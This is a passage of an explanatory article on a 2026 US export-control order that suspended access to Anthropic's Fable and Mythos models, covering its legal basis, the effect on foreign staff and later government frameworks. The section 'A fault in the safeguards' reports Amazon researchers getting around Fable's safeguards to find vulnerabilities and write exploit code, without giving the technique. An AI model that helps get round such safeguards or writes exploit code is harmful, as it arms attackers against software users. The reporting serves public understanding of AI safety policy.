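Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military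 intelligence*).

On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had skipped steps that the 2018 act requires, such as public notice. They asked Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether other AI developers had received or would receive similar letters.

### A fault in the safeguards

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the letter by reporting a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

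The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the technique could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was testing its own product, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. The administration published no evidence of its own.

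Whoever was right, barring people by nationality was an odd remedy. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a Russian criminal could. Anthropic's foreign engineers had little need for it, since some of them presumably worked on the model without the public safeguards. The order also covered Canadians and Britons, although the military intelligence rule concerns a short list of hostile countries. Most likely, the administration wanted the models offline quickly and used export law because it was readily available.

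Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that a control on the model could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix it. Anthropic did produce a fix within the two and a half weeks. It trained an additional classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also increases the number of harmless coding requests that are blocked.

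### Does using a model count as exporting it?

A customer who uses Fable sends a question to a data centre and gets an answer back, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Whether anything has been exported depends on what the law is supposed to control, and Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling the weights, the answers and access to the running model.

The model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would not apply to ordinary customers.

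A model's answer can be controlled technology, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick named the two models without identifying any kind of answer that would be controlled. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items.

The remaining issue is access, where the department's own past statements weaken its case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In 2016 it added that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The House also seems to have thought the department lacked power over remote use, since in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act to grant that power.

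According to the Harvard Law Review, the department's best reply would probably be the risk of distillation. The argument is that if enough questions can extract a model's abilities, letting people ask them amounts to handing over the model. But a skilled programmer can also partly reconstruct source code from object code, and the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover object code. Distillation also takes a huge number of answers, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on one engineer asking one question.

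The department would have a stronger case for restricting some of Anthropic's own staff. An engineer who can open the file of weights has direct access to the technology, and according to the Harvard Law Review, such access is probably a release. An order covering only weights and source code would therefore be more likely to survive in court than the June one. It would affect employees but not customers. Rozenshtein warns that, over time, a control on weights would make it very hard for American labs to get the foreign researchers they need.

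No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned. One of its lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

In November the department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, not to models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with their own or their parent's headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Because the rule depends on where companies are headquartered, it doesn't resolve the question about an Indian engineer using a model in San Francisco.

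### How much Anthropic needed its foreign staff

Anthropic has not published how many of its employees lost access. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that many were foreign nationals and that applying the rule to every lab might make developing frontier models illegal. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs at up to 70% and concludes that such a ban locks out most of the labs' engineers. That conclusion doesn't follow from the figure, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or have green cards, and the June order did not cover them. The OpenAI director's estimate that roughly half of OpenAI's research team aren't US persons is a better guide, although it isn't about Anthropic.

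The second letter is better evidence of how officials saw the matter. When they began to relax the controls, Anthropic's foreign staff were in the first group to regain access, and it was access to the more dangerous of the two models. The sentence that restored their access, as Axios quotes it, makes no exception for Chinese nationals, even though Lutnick had cited Chinese military intelligence as a reason for the controls. Lutnick wrote only that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but officials had evidently decided either that these employees weren't the danger or that the company couldn't do without them.

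The episode can't tell us how much research a lab would lose under a lasting ban.

The foreign staff were without Mythos 5 for ten weekdays, but they kept their jobs and could still use Anthropic's older models. The company was also in a crisis, so many Americans there must have dropped their usual work too. Nobody has published a measure of either group's output. Anthropic could compare foreign and American members of the same teams before and after June 12, but that would mostly show how much researchers rely on the newest model as a tool. A ban that forced foreign staff out of their jobs would also deprive the company of their knowledge.

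The new classifier doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic finished it while many of its researchers were locked out, which might mean it could manage without them. But they may have helped in ways that didn't require using the model, such as preparing training data, and the company might have finished sooner with everyone at work.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Outsiders can't check this, because labs don't publish who leaves or where they go. The quick reversal probably reassured some researchers, but others may have noticed that the government could cut them off from their work in 90 minutes, whatever their record.

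### What each side concluded

Administration officials presented the outcome as a success. A Commerce Department spokesman stressed that it had resolved its concerns in just two weeks.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it asked for a process set out in law, with transparent rules based on technical facts. After the controls ended, it promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for testing. The Information reported that the ban raised fears at OpenAI and other labs of a wider crackdown on foreign AI talent.

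Lawyers mostly looked at what the department might do next. Mayer Brown set out two readings. Under the narrow one, officials worried about what these particular models could do in a cyberattack. Under the broad one, a foreign employee who develops or maintains a lab's AI systems could need a licence, whether she works in the United States or abroad. The firm suggested the department could instead publish a control in a temporary category of its list, so that every developer knew which capabilities would trigger it. Just Security argues that labs shouldn't have to infer the rules from letters to single companies.

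Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. The advice is sensible for any one company, but following it could make another ban more likely. The June order was disruptive because Anthropic had to cut off its American customers as well, and both sides wanted a quick settlement. If labs could exclude only foreign persons, officials could impose a ban with much less disruption and would be under less pressure to lift it.

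### Foreign staff and later models

The June 30 withdrawal applied only to the Mythos and Fable models. Later models from other companies fall under the ordinary rules, so a foreign employee doesn't need a licence to use one unless the model gives her controlled technology or the department sends another letter.

OpenAI was the first to be affected. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a general release in July (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The limits OpenAI announced applied to customers. The Center for American Progress argues that the threat of export controls now makes such requests voluntary in name only.

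In August the White House agreed on a framework with the leading companies but did not publish it. Developers may give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the models would be kept in high-security environments during this period, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models".

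It isn't clear whose employees these are. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads the passage as a limit on the lab's own staff. None of the published accounts mentions nationality. If the limit applies to lab staff and depends on their jobs, it would resemble the access controls that supporters of vetting recommend and treat Lin Mei the same as her American colleagues. The government has asked for models that are nearly ready to launch, so most of the research would be over before any limit began.

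In September, people involved told Axios that they still didn't know who would have access to models under review (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

A new restriction on foreign staff might not become public. The Commerce Department doesn't publish "is informed" letters, and the public learned of Anthropic's because the company had to explain why its models were unavailable. A lab could obey an order covering only its employees without cutting off customers.
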